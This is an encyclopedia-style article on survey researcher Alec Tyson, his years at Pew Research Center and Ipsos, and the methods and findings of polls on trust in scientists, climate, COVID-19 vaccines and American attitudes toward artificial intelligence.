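# Alec Tyson: survey researcher at Pew Research Center and Ipsos

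## Career, colleagues and how the surveys are made

Alec Tyson is an American survey researcher who heads the US polling practice of Ipsos, a Paris-based market research and polling company. He joined in July 2025 as senior vice president and lead pollster (Ipsos, 2025). In April 2026 he was still listed as a senior vice president and was the contact for a Reuters/Ipsos poll (Ipsos, 2026). Before joining Ipsos, he worked for almost eighteen years at Pew Research Center in Washington. For the last five, he was associate director of science and society research and helped run surveys on climate change, COVID-19, trust in scientists and artificial intelligence (AI).

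Pew calls itself a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank". It conducts opinion polls and demographic research and takes no positions on policy, according to its standard description in Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American charity, owns the center and is its primary funder. Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Pew Research Center* (2026) traces the center to the Times Mirror Center, a polling project of 1990, and dates its present form to 2004. Ballotpedia's *Pew Research Center* names the pollster Andrew Kohut as founder and gives a budget of just under $40 million for 2014.

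The neutrality rule also applies to staff. Pew Research Center states in its expert directory that its experts "do not make policy recommendations". So when Tyson, while at Pew, spoke about what Americans wanted from government or scientists, he was reporting survey results, which should not be taken as his own opinion. The rule still leaves room for judgment about which questions are worth asking and how to word them.

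### From politics to science

Neither the Ipsos announcement nor Pew Research Center's biography of Tyson gives his education or the year he started, but old staff lists narrow down the year. In 2007 the center's polling arm, then called the Pew Research Center for the People & the Press, printed the names of its entire staff at the end of its reports. Tyson is not on the list attached to a September 2007 survey, but *Social Networking and Online Videos Take Off*, based on interviews from the last two weeks of December 2007, lists him. He probably started between the two, unless he had already worked in one of Pew's other projects. That was about seventeen and a half years before July 2025, which Ipsos rounded up to "two decades".

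Tyson began as a research assistant, one of two on a December 2007 staff list of fourteen people. Kohut was the director. Michael Dimock, then an associate director, is now Pew's president. Carroll Doherty, the other associate director, was still Tyson's superior on the politics team in 2020. The polling in 2007 was done by telephone. Interviewers reached 1,430 adults, 341 of them on cell phones, and asked where they got their news about the coming presidential campaign.

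Tyson's author page at Pew Research Center has short articles on day-to-day politics from 2013 onward. Two from September 2013 compared that autumn's government shutdown with those of 1995 and 1996. Another, from July 2014, compared Barack Obama's ratings with George W. Bush's. In July 2016 Tyson reported that 54% of Republican and Republican-leaning voters expected disagreements to keep many in the party from supporting Donald Trump, while 38% expected the party to unite. The question measured what voters expected of other Republicans, which is a poor guide to what they would do themselves.

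The best known of these pieces, Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump's victory*, came out on November 9, 2016, the day after the election. In it, Tyson and his colleague Shiva Maniam compared how groups of voters had split in that election and in earlier ones. The gap between voters with and without a college degree was the widest since 1980. Graduates backed Hillary Clinton by 9 points and everyone else backed Trump by 8, whereas in 2012 both groups had preferred Obama, by 2 and 4 points respectively. Among white voters, Trump led by 39 points among those without a degree and by 4 among graduates, compared with Mitt Romney's leads of 25 and 14 in 2012. Trump's lead among white voters as a whole was 21 points, close to Romney's 20, because he gained among those without degrees but lost ground among graduates. The split by sex was also wide, with women preferring Clinton by 12 points and men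 preferring Trump by the same margin.

These numbers came from the national exit poll, which Edison Research ran for a consortium of news organizations, not from Pew's own surveys. Tyson and Maniam used the figures that CNN had published by 11 a.m. that morning and warned that the consortium might still reweight them. The title slightly overstates what the method can show. An exit poll of this kind shows which groups moved and by how much, but not why.

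Tyson moved to science in the late spring of 2020. The acknowledgments pages of Pew's reports are the better evidence for this date, because its website puts a person's latest job title under old articles. On May 21, Pew Research Center (2020) credited a science team that did not include Tyson. In early June, Pew Research Center's *In Changing U.S. Electorate, Race and Education Remain Stark Dividing Lines* listed him as a senior researcher on the politics team. By June 23 he was associate director for science and society and the first-named author on a report about government and climate (Tyson and Kennedy, 2020, *Acknowledgments*). A survey report takes more than three weeks to write, so he had presumably been working on both teams for a while.

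Tyson's biography eventually reflected his change of subject. Pew's version lists his topics as "U.S. generations", partisanship, climate change and trust in scientists. *Alec Tyson*, his speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, has almost the same text but lists artificial intelligence instead of generations.

### The people above and beside him

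Tyson did not head the science team. When he arrived, its director was Cary Funk, who had specialized in public understanding of science for nearly two decades. According to Science Media Hub's *Cary Funk*, she had earlier directed the Life Sciences Surveys, a series of national surveys on science, at Virginia Commonwealth University. Funk was still director in February 2023, when the AI report appeared. One undated Pew Research Center list names no director and puts Tyson first, probably because it dates from a gap between two directors, but it does not give him the title.

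By May 2024 the director was Eileen Yam. The credits of a joint project with Pew's data science group list her in that role, with Tyson directly below her (Pew Research Center, 2024). Yam came from public health and, according to Pew Research Center, had spent two decades on social science and health research in more than 20 countries, for employers such as the Population Council.

Three colleagues are repeatedly named with Tyson on the science reports. Brian Kennedy was already a senior researcher on the team when Tyson joined, and he is the first author of the 2023 report on awareness of AI. Giancarlo Pasquini has been a research associate since at least February 2023. An undated Pew Research Center list shows that Emma Kikuchi started as a research assistant while Funk was still in charge, and she later became a research analyst. All three were still at Pew in May 2026, when Kennedy and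 Pula (2026), in *Acknowledgments*, credited the team behind a new climate report. Their list also includes Galen Stocking, the associate director under Yam.

Stocking holds the title that Tyson gave up but has a different background. He is a political scientist who, according to Pew Research Center, uses large datasets and computational methods to study how people consume news. However, he was once a fellow at a center for the study of nanotechnology in society.

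According to the Ipsos announcement, Tyson designed studies and directed research at Pew. That is a fair description of an associate director's work, though he did not do it alone. Pew describes its reports as "a collaborative effort", and the credits support this. The December 2022 survey on AI had a research team of six. Six methodologists under Courtney Kennedy guided the project from outside the science team, and Ipsos staff tested the questionnaire on computers and phones.

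### How the American Trends Panel works

Most of Pew's science surveys during Tyson's years there used the American Trends Panel, a standing group of respondents that Pew created in 2014. Pew recruited the panel's members by random sampling, so nearly every American adult had a chance of being chosen. This makes the panel probability-based and gives its surveys a sound basis for a margin of error, which a website poll open to any visitor lacks. The survey of December 12–18, 2022, which tested how well people recognize AI in everyday products, shows how the panel works. The figures are from Kennedy and colleagues.

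Pew recruits its panel from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers somewhere between the low 90s and 98 percent of the population. It writes to a random sample of households and asks one randomly selected adult in each to complete an online survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. In 2020 Pew began sending a paper questionnaire, $5 and a return envelope to households that did not respond, and it invited some of the people who mailed the questionnaire back to join. Adults without internet access at home receive a tablet and a wireless connection so they can take part.

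Pew began recruiting members by mail in 2018. Before that, it recruited them at the end of telephone surveys. Of the 12,448 active members in December 2022, about 23% had joined by telephone and 77% by mail.

Pew emailed all 12,448 people an invitation to the survey, also texted those who had agreed to it, and sent up to two reminders. It offered everyone who finished between $5 and $20, with larger amounts intended for groups that are harder to reach. Of those invited, 1,134 never logged on and 237 quit partway. Pew removed eight interviews for careless answering, such as always picking the first option. The final sample was 11,004 people, a response rate of 88%.

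The 88% looks splendid, but it describes only the people who were still in the panel. About once a year Pew drops members who have missed several surveys in a row, and this naturally raises the rate among the rest. The cumulative response rate counts the losses at every stage. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered a recruitment survey. Of those it then invited, 71% agreed to join, and 49% of the joiners were still active when the December survey began. Multiplying these with the last step gives

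$$0.12 \times 0.71 \times 0.49 \times 0.88 \approx 0.037,$$

which Pew rounds to 4%. For every 100 adults in the original random samples, in other words, about four ended up in the results.

Weighting, which counts some respondents more than others, is the main way to correct the distortions this can cause. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being selected at recruitment. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches outside benchmarks for the population's age, sex, education, race, region, party, religion, internet use and several other traits. These include volunteering, presumably because people who volunteer are also more likely to take surveys.

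Weighting changed the sample's income mix. Lower-income adults gave 2,283 of the 11,004 interviews, or 21%, but make up 28% of the weighted sample. Upper-income adults fall from 24% to 18%. On average, a lower-income respondent counted for about 1.35 people and an upper-income one for 0.75. Pew does not weight on income, so the change must have come from weighting on traits related to income, most likely education.

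Survey weights can only be as good as their benchmarks. Pew takes its benchmarks for age and education from large Census Bureau surveys, but relies on its own reference survey for party and religion. That survey has sampling error and nonresponse like any other, and a mistake in it would carry over into every survey that uses it.

### What the margin of error covers

Pew reported a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.4 percentage points for the December 2022 survey, at the 95% confidence level. The margin accounts for chance in who was sampled. If Pew repeated the sampling many times and put a margin calculated this way around each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the figure that a survey of everybody would have produced.

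For a simple random sample of 11,004 people, with opinion split evenly (the case in which chance matters most), the margin would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{11{,}004}} \approx 0.0093,$$

or about 0.9 points. Pew's figure is one and a half times as large, and the reason is mostly the weighting. When some people count for more than others, the result depends more heavily on fewer answers and so varies more from sample to sample. Statisticians express this as a design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. The margin goes with the square root of the variance, so the design effect here is about 1.5 squared, or 2.25. Because Pew rounds its margin to one decimal, the true value could lie anywhere from about 2.1 to 2.4.

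Dividing 11,004 by 2.25 gives an effective sample size of roughly 4,900. For estimating a national percentage, Pew's 11,004 weighted interviews are about as precise as 4,900 from a perfect simple random sample. Pew limits this loss of precision by trimming the most extreme weights, the top and bottom 1%, though this makes the sample match the population slightly less closely.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Only 930 respondents were under 30, and their margin was 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 for those 65 and over. The margin for the difference between the two groups is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, or about 5 points. A three-point difference between them could therefore easily be due to chance, even with 11,004 people in the sample.

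The margin of error covers only chance. Suppose that 50% of the people who took part hold some opinion, compared with 45% of those who dropped out along the way, and that weighting does not narrow the gap. With a cumulative response rate of 4%, the true figure is close to 45%, so the survey is off by almost five points, more than three times its stated margin. A low response rate does not prove that such a gap exists. If the people who decline are like those who accept, after accounting for age, education, party and other traits, the result is as sound at a 4% response rate as at 40%. But the margin of error does not show whether they are alike, and recruiting more people in the same way would not show it either. This is a particular concern for surveys on science, since people who care about science may be more willing to answer questions about it.

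The 371 Asian adults in the sample were mainly English speakers, and Pew warned that they might not represent Asian Americans as a whole.

Pew routinely cautions that question wording and the practical difficulties of conducting surveys can introduce error or bias. Tyson wrote about one such difficulty, question order, in a December 2013 article on polls about the federal deficit. He argued that pollsters, who worry a great deal about wording, should worry just as much about order, because a question often changes the answers to the next one. In December 2022, Pew shuffled most of its questions about recognizing AI so that different people saw them in a different order. Shuffling spreads the effect of order across the questions but doesn't address the effect of wording, which was the same for everyone.

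## Repeated surveys on climate, COVID-19 and trust in scientists

Between 2020 and 2025, Tyson wrote mostly about climate and energy, COVID-19, and Americans' trust in scientists. Nearly all of this work relied on trend questions, which Pew repeats in the same words over the years. Such questions measure changes in opinion better than they measure its level. Any wording biases the answers a little, but the bias should stay about the same each time, so most of it cancels out when one year's result is subtracted from another's.

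The best known of them concerns scientists. In the topline (the document that lists a survey's questions and overall results) for the October 2025 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), the question begins "How much confidence, if any, do you have in each of the following" and ends "to act in the best interests of the public?" People can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all. Everyone rates the military, police officers, elected officials and several other groups, but half the sample rates "scientists" and the other half "medical scientists", presumably so that one answer does not affect the other.

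Splitting the sample makes small changes harder to detect. The October 2025 survey of 5,111 respondents had a margin of error of 1.7 points for the full sample, 2.4 points for each half, and about 3.4 points for a change between two halves of that size. The 2024 survey had nearly twice as many respondents (9,593), and APS News (2024) reported that Tyson called that year's three-point rise in confidence "statistically significant". With halves as small as those in 2025, the same rise would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

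Changing how people take a survey can also distort a trend. In September 2019 Pew asked, by telephone and on its online panel, whether stricter environmental laws are worth the cost. On the panel, 65% said yes, compared with 61% by telephone. Telephone interviewers also accepted answers such as "both" or "don't know", which the online form did not offer. Pew prints its telephone results in separate tables for this reason. Anyone who combined the two series would mistake the four-point difference for a change in opinion.

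### Confidence in scientists since 2016

The table combines that topline with party figures from Kennedy, Tyson and Funk (2022), *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Other Groups Declines*, and Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* Each party includes independents who lean toward it.

| Survey | Great deal of confidence in medical scientists (%) | At least a fair amount in scientists (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
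|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 24 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| January 2019 | 35 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| April 2020 | 43 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| November 2020 | 40 | 84 | 77 | 91 |
| December 2021 | 29 | 77 | 63 | 90 |
| September 2022 | 30 | 77 | 63 | 89 |
| October 2023 | 25 | 73 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 30 | 76 | 66 | 88 |
| October 2025 | 29 | 77 | 65 | 90 |

The last two columns break down confidence in scientists, not medical scientists.

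Strong confidence in medical scientists rose from 35% before the pandemic to 43% in its first weeks. It was still 40% in November 2020 but fell to 29% in the survey Pew published in February 2022. Later readings have risen and fallen without a clear trend.

The size of the decline depends on the starting year. Kennedy and Kikuchi find a clear loss of confidence since 2019 and 2020, when it was near its peak. But the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists was about the same in October 2025 (77%) as in 2016 (76%). The 2016 figure is less comparable because some people answered by mail and Pew had until then recruited its panel only by telephone. Still, confidence rose over several surveys before the pandemic, and Kennedy noted this rise too, according to ABC 17 News' *Americans' trust in science declining, Pew survey says*.

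In *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024), 76% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists mean well by the public, which is narrower than "trust in science". Only 43% thought scientists usually make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people do. Respondents were divided over whether scientists should take part in policy debates, with 51% in favor and 48% preferring that they stick to establishing facts. Most respondents (89%) thought research scientists were intelligent, while 65% thought they were honest and 45% thought they were good communicators.

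A second trend question asks whether science has had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society. *Americans' Trust in Scientists, Positive Views of Science Continue to Decline* (Kennedy and Tyson 2023) reported that the share answering "mostly positive" fell from 73% in January 2019 to 57% in October 2023. Only 8% answered "mostly negative", up from 3%, while the share who said the good and bad effects are equal rose from 23% to 34%. By October 2025 "mostly positive" had recovered slightly, to 61%.

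### Vaccines, intended and received

Tyson and Funk also tracked whether people planned to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In May 2020, 72% said they would definitely or probably get one if it were available that day. The share fell to 51% in September and rose to 60% in November, shortly before the first vaccines became available. In February 2021 it reached 69%, which now included the 19% who had already received at least one dose as well as the 50% who planned to get vaccinated.

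Until then the question had been about a vaccine that did not yet exist, so the answers reflected people's feelings about its development as much as their plans. Later surveys asked what people had done. In early 2024, according to Pew Research Center, 28% said they had received an updated vaccine since the previous fall, and 20% saw the virus as a major threat to public health. The 28% is not comparable with the earlier 69%, which partly measured intentions and concerned a first vaccine in an emergency, while the later figure was about an extra dose when few people were worried.

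### Did the pandemic cause the fall?

Confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic, but the timing alone cannot establish that the pandemic, or the way scientists and officials handled it, was the cause. A presidential election, a change of government and many other events took place in the same months.

Confidence also fell in groups that had less to do with the virus. Between November 2020 and December 2021, the share with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell from 39% to 29%, a loss of about a quarter. Police officers also lost about a quarter (26% to 20%), school principals a third (21% to 14%) and the military more than a third (39% to 25%). Scientists did no worse than the others, so a general loss of trust in institutions could account for their whole decline. *The surprising truth about trust in science* cites research that also suggests this. The article also describes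 a sharp drop in strong confidence in the scientific community in 2022 in the General Social Survey, a separate American survey that began asking about it in 1973, so the decline is unlikely to be just an artifact of Pew's panel.

However, the comparison does not rule out the possibility that the pandemic lowered trust in scientists. School principals had to close and reopen schools, and police officers sometimes had to enforce restrictions. If the pandemic lowered trust in everyone, comparing scientists with other groups would hide its effect.

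Between April 2020 and December 2021, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell by 22 points, while among Democrats it fell by one. Everyone lived through the same pandemic, so the disease alone does not explain the decline. Perhaps Republicans objected more to restrictions and vaccine mandates, or listened to different politicians. But Kennedy and colleagues found that Republicans' confidence in elected officials also fell by 22 points over that period, and in school principals by 27, so even the partisan part of the decline was not specific to scientists.

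The breakdown also depends on which answers one counts. Between November 2020 and December 2021, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in scientists fell 12 points among Democrats (55% to 43%) and 9 points among Republicans (22% to 13%). Most of the Democrats who no longer gave that answer moved only to "a fair amount", and the table above counts both.

Republican confidence in scientists did not recover when Donald Trump returned to office. It was 66% just before the 2024 election and 65% a year later. This suggests that the 22-point decline was not simply a reaction to a Democrat becoming president, although 14 of those points came after November 2020. Some other opinions about science do change with the president's party. The share of Democrats who think the US is losing ground in science rose from 37% in 2023 to 65% in October 2025, under Trump, while the share of Republicans who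 think so fell from 44% to 32%.

Better evidence would track individuals, because party averages can diverge without anyone changing their mind about scientists, if people who distrust them become Republicans and people who trust them leave the party. Since Pew surveys a standing panel, it could in principle follow members who answered in both 2020 and 2021 and group them by their party in 2020. To isolate the pandemic's effect, researchers would also need to compare otherwise similar places that had different death rates or restrictions, with measurements from before and after. A randomized experiment could test one possible mechanism, for instance by showing some people examples of changing health guidance and then asking everyone about scientists. The trend reports include none of these analyses, which aren't necessary for describing the trends.

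### Climate, energy and generations

In April 2021 Pew surveyed 13,749 adults about climate change for *Gen Z, Millennials Stand Out for Climate Change Activism, Social Media Engagement*, by Tyson, Kennedy and Funk (2021). Young adults are scarce in most surveys, so Pew added people aged 18 to 24 from KnowledgePanel, the probability-based panel run by Ipsos. This gave Pew 912 members of Generation Z, which it defined as people born after 1996.

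In the past year, 32% of Generation Z and 28% of Millennials (born 1981 to 1996) had donated money, volunteered, contacted an official or attended a rally over climate change, compared with 21% of Baby Boomers and older people. A third of all adults supported giving up fossil fuels altogether. The gap between generations was wider on this question, with 43% of Generation Z and 25% of the oldest group in favor.

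Party mattered more than age. Half of Democrats wanted to phase out fossil fuels, compared with 12% of Republicans, and 87% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans thought reducing the effects of climate change should be a top priority. Age still mattered within the Republican Party, where 49% of Generation Z gave climate change top priority, compared with 26% of Boomers and older people.

A single survey cannot show whether such a gap is generational or whether today's young Republicans will come to agree with their elders as they age. The same survey found that 63% of Generation Z Republicans put renewable energy ahead of fossil fuels. Four years later, only 51% of Republicans under 30 did, down 16 points from a year earlier. A view that can change this quickly is probably not a fixed trait of a generation, although the two age groups do not match exactly.

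The later figure comes from *Americans' Views on Energy at the Start of Trump's Second Term* (Kennedy, Kikuchi and Tyson, 2025), published in June, a month before Tyson joined Ipsos. Of the 5,085 adults surveyed, 60% thought the country should put renewable energy first, down from 79% in 2020. In 2020, 65% of Republicans favored renewables over fossil fuels, but by 2025, 67% favored fossil fuels. Among Democrats, 86% still put renewables first. Building more wind power had the support of 87% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. Support for nuclear power, however, had risen in both parties, to 59% overall.

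The decline has continued since Tyson left. In March 2026, a few weeks into the war with Iran, 57% of the 3,524 adults surveyed prioritized renewables (83% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans), according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

Part of the recent decline may be due to changes in the question. Until 2023 one of the two answers was "Developing alternative sources, such as wind, solar and hydrogen technology". In 2024 Pew gave that version to a random half of the sample and a shorter one, "Expanding wind, solar and hydrogen production", to the other half. The old version got 65% and the new one 62%. In 2025 Pew tested dropping hydrogen in the same way, and both versions got 60%. The details are in the footnotes of the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), and they allow a rough correction. From 2023 to 2026 the published series falls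 by 10 points, from 67% to 57%. Counting only changes between identical wordings gives

$$(67-65) + (62-60) + (60-57) = 7.$$

The other three points are the gap between the two versions in 2024, and that gap could be due to chance. Either way, most of the 22-point fall since 2020 remains.

### Thirty-two conversations

In May 2023 Pew used interviews to study why some people are unmoved by warnings about the climate, which these survey percentages do not explain. Moderators held online interviews of about half an hour with 32 adults who did not consider climate change a top priority and did not think humans were the main cause of warming. Pew's researchers then read the transcripts, listed recurring themes and coded each interview for them. Pasquini, Alison Spencer, Tyson and Funk reported the results in *Why Some Americans Do Not See Urgency on Climate Change* (2023).

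A companion survey had found that 26% of Americans attributed warming mostly to natural patterns and another 14% saw no solid evidence of it. The interviews explored the reasoning behind such answers. Many participants had heard climate change called a crisis and took the word as a sign that somebody wanted something from them. They distrusted the national news media, but many wanted to hear more from climate scientists, provided the scientists stuck to facts. Several were happy to support clean water or local conservation and objected mainly to mandates, such as a ban on new gasoline cars. Researchers can't learn from a survey that alarm itself puts some people off unless they think to ask about it.

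The interviews cannot show how common these views are among skeptics, including the view that climate change is a hoax, which two of the 32 participants expressed. The market research firm Sago found the participants in its own database, and Pew selected them for their opinions and for a mix of parties, regions and education. According to Pew's account of the method, Pew also excluded everyone over 59 and anyone who had heard nothing about climate issues. Even a random sample of 32 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

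The interviews also don't prove that talk of a crisis makes people skeptical, although the authors suggest that it "appears to be having the opposite effect" on some of the public. Participants did say so, but somebody who already doubts that the climate is in danger will naturally find the warnings overblown, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read either an alarming or a sober account of the same facts and comparing their views afterwards.

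## How AI entered the work at Pew

Tyson's work on AI began with a survey of 10,260 adults that Pew ran in November 2021. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reported the results the following March. Tyson wrote it with Cary Funk, also from the science team, and Lee Rainie and Monica Anderson, who studied the internet and technology. Pew's internet researchers had studied the subject longer, having polled Americans on automation, algorithms and facial recognition between 2017 and 2019. Pew announced the report as the first in an ongoing series, according to EU Reporter (2022).

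The survey asked about three uses of AI: facial recognition by police, programs that social media companies use to find false information, and driverless cars. It also covered three "human enhancements", technologies that would extend what people can do. These were brain chips for faster thinking, gene editing to protect babies from serious disease, and robotic exoskeletons for manual workers.

### Asking about AI or about its uses

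When a survey asks about AI in general, one person may think of a spam filter and another of a robot from a film, and the result averages their answers. Pew therefore opened each of the six topics with a short description of one technology and its purpose, then asked a series of questions about it.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally. But 57% were excited about AI that could do household chores, and only 9% about AI that could make important life decisions for people. The same respondents answered all three questions, so it is hard to tell from the general figures which uses of AI they would welcome or resist.

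The drawback of specific questions is that the answers apply only to the use described. In Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2022), 46% of respondents thought widespread facial recognition by police would be good for society and 27% thought it would be bad. Only 19% wanted social media sites to identify people in photos automatically, and 57% were opposed. Answers also varied between police uses, with 61% accepting scans of people at protests and 31% accepting scans of people as they walk down the street.

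Descriptions can also influence answers. A fifth of respondents had heard nothing about facial recognition by police, so they had little information beyond Pew's two-sentence description, which mentioned looking for suspects and monitoring crowds but not mistakes. When a later question mentioned a small chance that the program was wrong, 70% said a match should not be enough for an arrest.

Pew also asked people who were more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words. Of this group, 19% named the loss of jobs, 16% surveillance, hacking or privacy, 12% a loss of human connection, and 8% AI becoming too powerful or outsmarting people. Only 37% of adults were asked, so about 7% of all adults gave jobs as their main reason and about 3% gave AI's power. People answered with what came to mind first, and many others might have agreed with either worry if Pew had asked about it directly.

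### Three reports from December 2022

Pew's next AI survey began in December 2022, twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tyson helped turn the results into three publications, all in February 2023.

One was the awareness study by Kennedy and colleagues, which included a test of six multiple-choice questions. In each, people picked which of four things uses AI or answered "not sure". For email, the right answer was sorting out spam, and the wrong ones included scheduling a message. The email question was the hardest, with 51% getting it right, and the one about fitness trackers was the easiest, at 68%. On average people got 3.7 of the six right, and 30% got them all. If knowing one answer had nothing to do with knowing another, only about 5% would have had a perfect score, so the questions seem to measure a common kind of knowledge.

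The test was less good at telling well-informed people apart. Pew fitted a standard model in which each question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which is how sharply it separates people who know more from people who know less. The chance that somebody with awareness $\theta$ answers correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

By Pew's estimates, an average person ($\theta = 0$) has an 81% chance of getting the fitness tracker question right ($a = 2.58$, $b = -0.57$) and still a 51% chance on the spam question ($a = 2.14$, $b = -0.02$). None of the questions was hard for the average person, so the 30% with perfect scores could include both attentive shoppers and computer scientists. 38% of men and 23% of women got everything right, but women chose "not sure" more often, so some of the gap may reflect willingness to guess.

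The second publication, Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), dealt with health care. It also found that 75% worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast than too slowly. People were much more favorable toward AI in skin cancer screening. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline*, show that 65% would want AI used in their own screening and 55% thought it would make diagnoses more accurate. CNN's Christensen, in *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds*, mistakenly gave 65% as the share who expected better accuracy.

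Two differences between the questions could explain why 60% were uncomfortable with a provider who "relied on" AI for diagnosis and treatment, while 65% favored AI being "used" in a skin cancer screening. The screening question named a single task, and it described AI as used rather than relied on. People may have minded the reliance more than the technology. Tyson's comments to CNN suggest this. He said there was a good amount of support for AI as one piece of a human judgment and "less so for AI to be the final decision-maker." His view fits the 2021 survey results, in which 70% opposed letting computer programs make the final decision on which patients get a treatment and 12% favored it.

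Tyson also told CNN that people were uncomfortable with AI in something as high-stakes and personal as health partly because they were still getting to know these technologies. But he added that people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard nothing about it both wanted to move carefully. On racial bias in medicine, he said some respondents expected AI to be more neutral than a human provider. One had written that a program would not judge patients by their clothes.

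Funk, Tyson and Kennedy (2023), in *How Americans view emerging uses of artificial intelligence*, covered nine applications. Pew asked each half of the sample about some of them, and the share calling an application a major advance for its field varied widely:

| Application | Major advance (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer | 45 | 34 |
| Robots that perform parts of surgery | 45 | 30 |
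| Predicting extreme weather | 38 | 28 |
| Breeding crops for drought and heat | 37 | 37 |
| Predicting protein structures | 33 | 47 |
| Producing images from keywords | 20 | 39 |
| Deciding doses of pain medication | 19 | 40 |
| Chatbots for mental health support | 11 | 47 |
| Writing news articles | 10 | 36 |

Many respondents probably formed these opinions on the spot. For protein structures, 79% had heard nothing about the application before Pew told them that it could help develop new treatments. Pew highlighted that 16% called AI-written news a major advance, but it counted only the third of adults who had heard of it. Among all respondents, the figure was 10%.

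### The concern-excitement question

The general question from 2021 became Pew's main measure of opinion about AI. Pew first describes AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures. It then asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew shuffles the first two answers and always puts "equally" last. The wording was the same in December 2022 and August 2023. In 2021, however, the question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to a footnote in Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

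| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 (published after Tyson left) | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 (published after Tyson left) | 52 | 37 | 9 |

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) has the newest figures. Nearly all of the rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. Most of it was a move from mixed feelings to concern, as the share with mixed feelings fell 10 points and the share who were excited fell 5.

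Tyson and Emma Kikuchi reported the jump in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, based on a survey of 11,201 adults. Opinion was more mixed when the survey asked whether AI was doing more to help or hurt in eight specific areas. On finding products online, 49% thought AI helped more and 15% thought it hurt more, but on keeping personal information private, 10% thought it helped more and 53% thought it hurt more. Between 35% and 49% were unsure, depending on the area. Pew had not asked these questions before, so the results cannot show whether opinion of particular uses worsened as general concern rose.

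### Why concern rose in 2023

The 14-point rise is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error for a change between two surveys of this size is about 2 points. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, Tyson said that, for an eight-month span, it was "a notable shift in public opinion." He also said awareness was growing. About 90% had now heard of AI, and the share who had heard a lot was up seven points.

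In the same outlet, Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, part of the ITIF think tank, blamed negative headlines and a debate in Washington that was mostly about risks. He also said that people usually worry less about a technology as they become familiar with it, but argued that this had not happened with AI because the term had come to mean something new. In 2021, he said, respondents had been thinking of very different technologies, and nobody was asking consumers about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

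At any one time, people more familiar with AI tended to be less concerned about it. In December 2022, 31% of those who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. On the awareness test, 31% of high scorers were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of low scorers. But by August 2023, concern had risen 16 points to 47% among people who had heard a lot, and 19 points to 58% among those who had heard a little.

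Nor can the growth of the better-informed group explain the national rise. Between the two surveys, the share who had heard a lot grew from 26% to 33%, while the share who had heard a little fell from 59% to 56% and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15% to 10%. Suppose each group had kept its December level of concern and only these sizes had changed. The effect on the national figure, in percentage points, would have been

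$$7 \times 0.31 - 3 \times 0.39 - 5c \approx 1 - 5c,$$

where $c$ is the proportion concerned among those who had heard nothing. Even if none of them had been concerned, the changed sizes would have added only one point. A value of about 0.46 fits the December total, and in that case they would have lowered concern by about a point. The rise came from greater concern within the groups.

Castro's rule about familiarity therefore doesn't explain what happened over time, and later surveys don't support it either. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, found that 47% had heard a lot about AI by June 2025, up from 26% in 2022, yet concern had hardly fallen from its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, whose familiarity with AI grew fastest, the share who had heard a lot rose by 29 points, to 62%, while the share who were more concerned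 than excited rose from 29% to 47%.

The effect of headlines is harder to judge because the published questions did not cover what people had read or watched. If bad press were the cause, one might expect concern to rise most among people who had heard the most about AI. It rose three points less among them, though a difference that small could be chance in groups of this size. Castro may be right about the press, but to confirm it, researchers would need to track what different people read and compare how their views changed.

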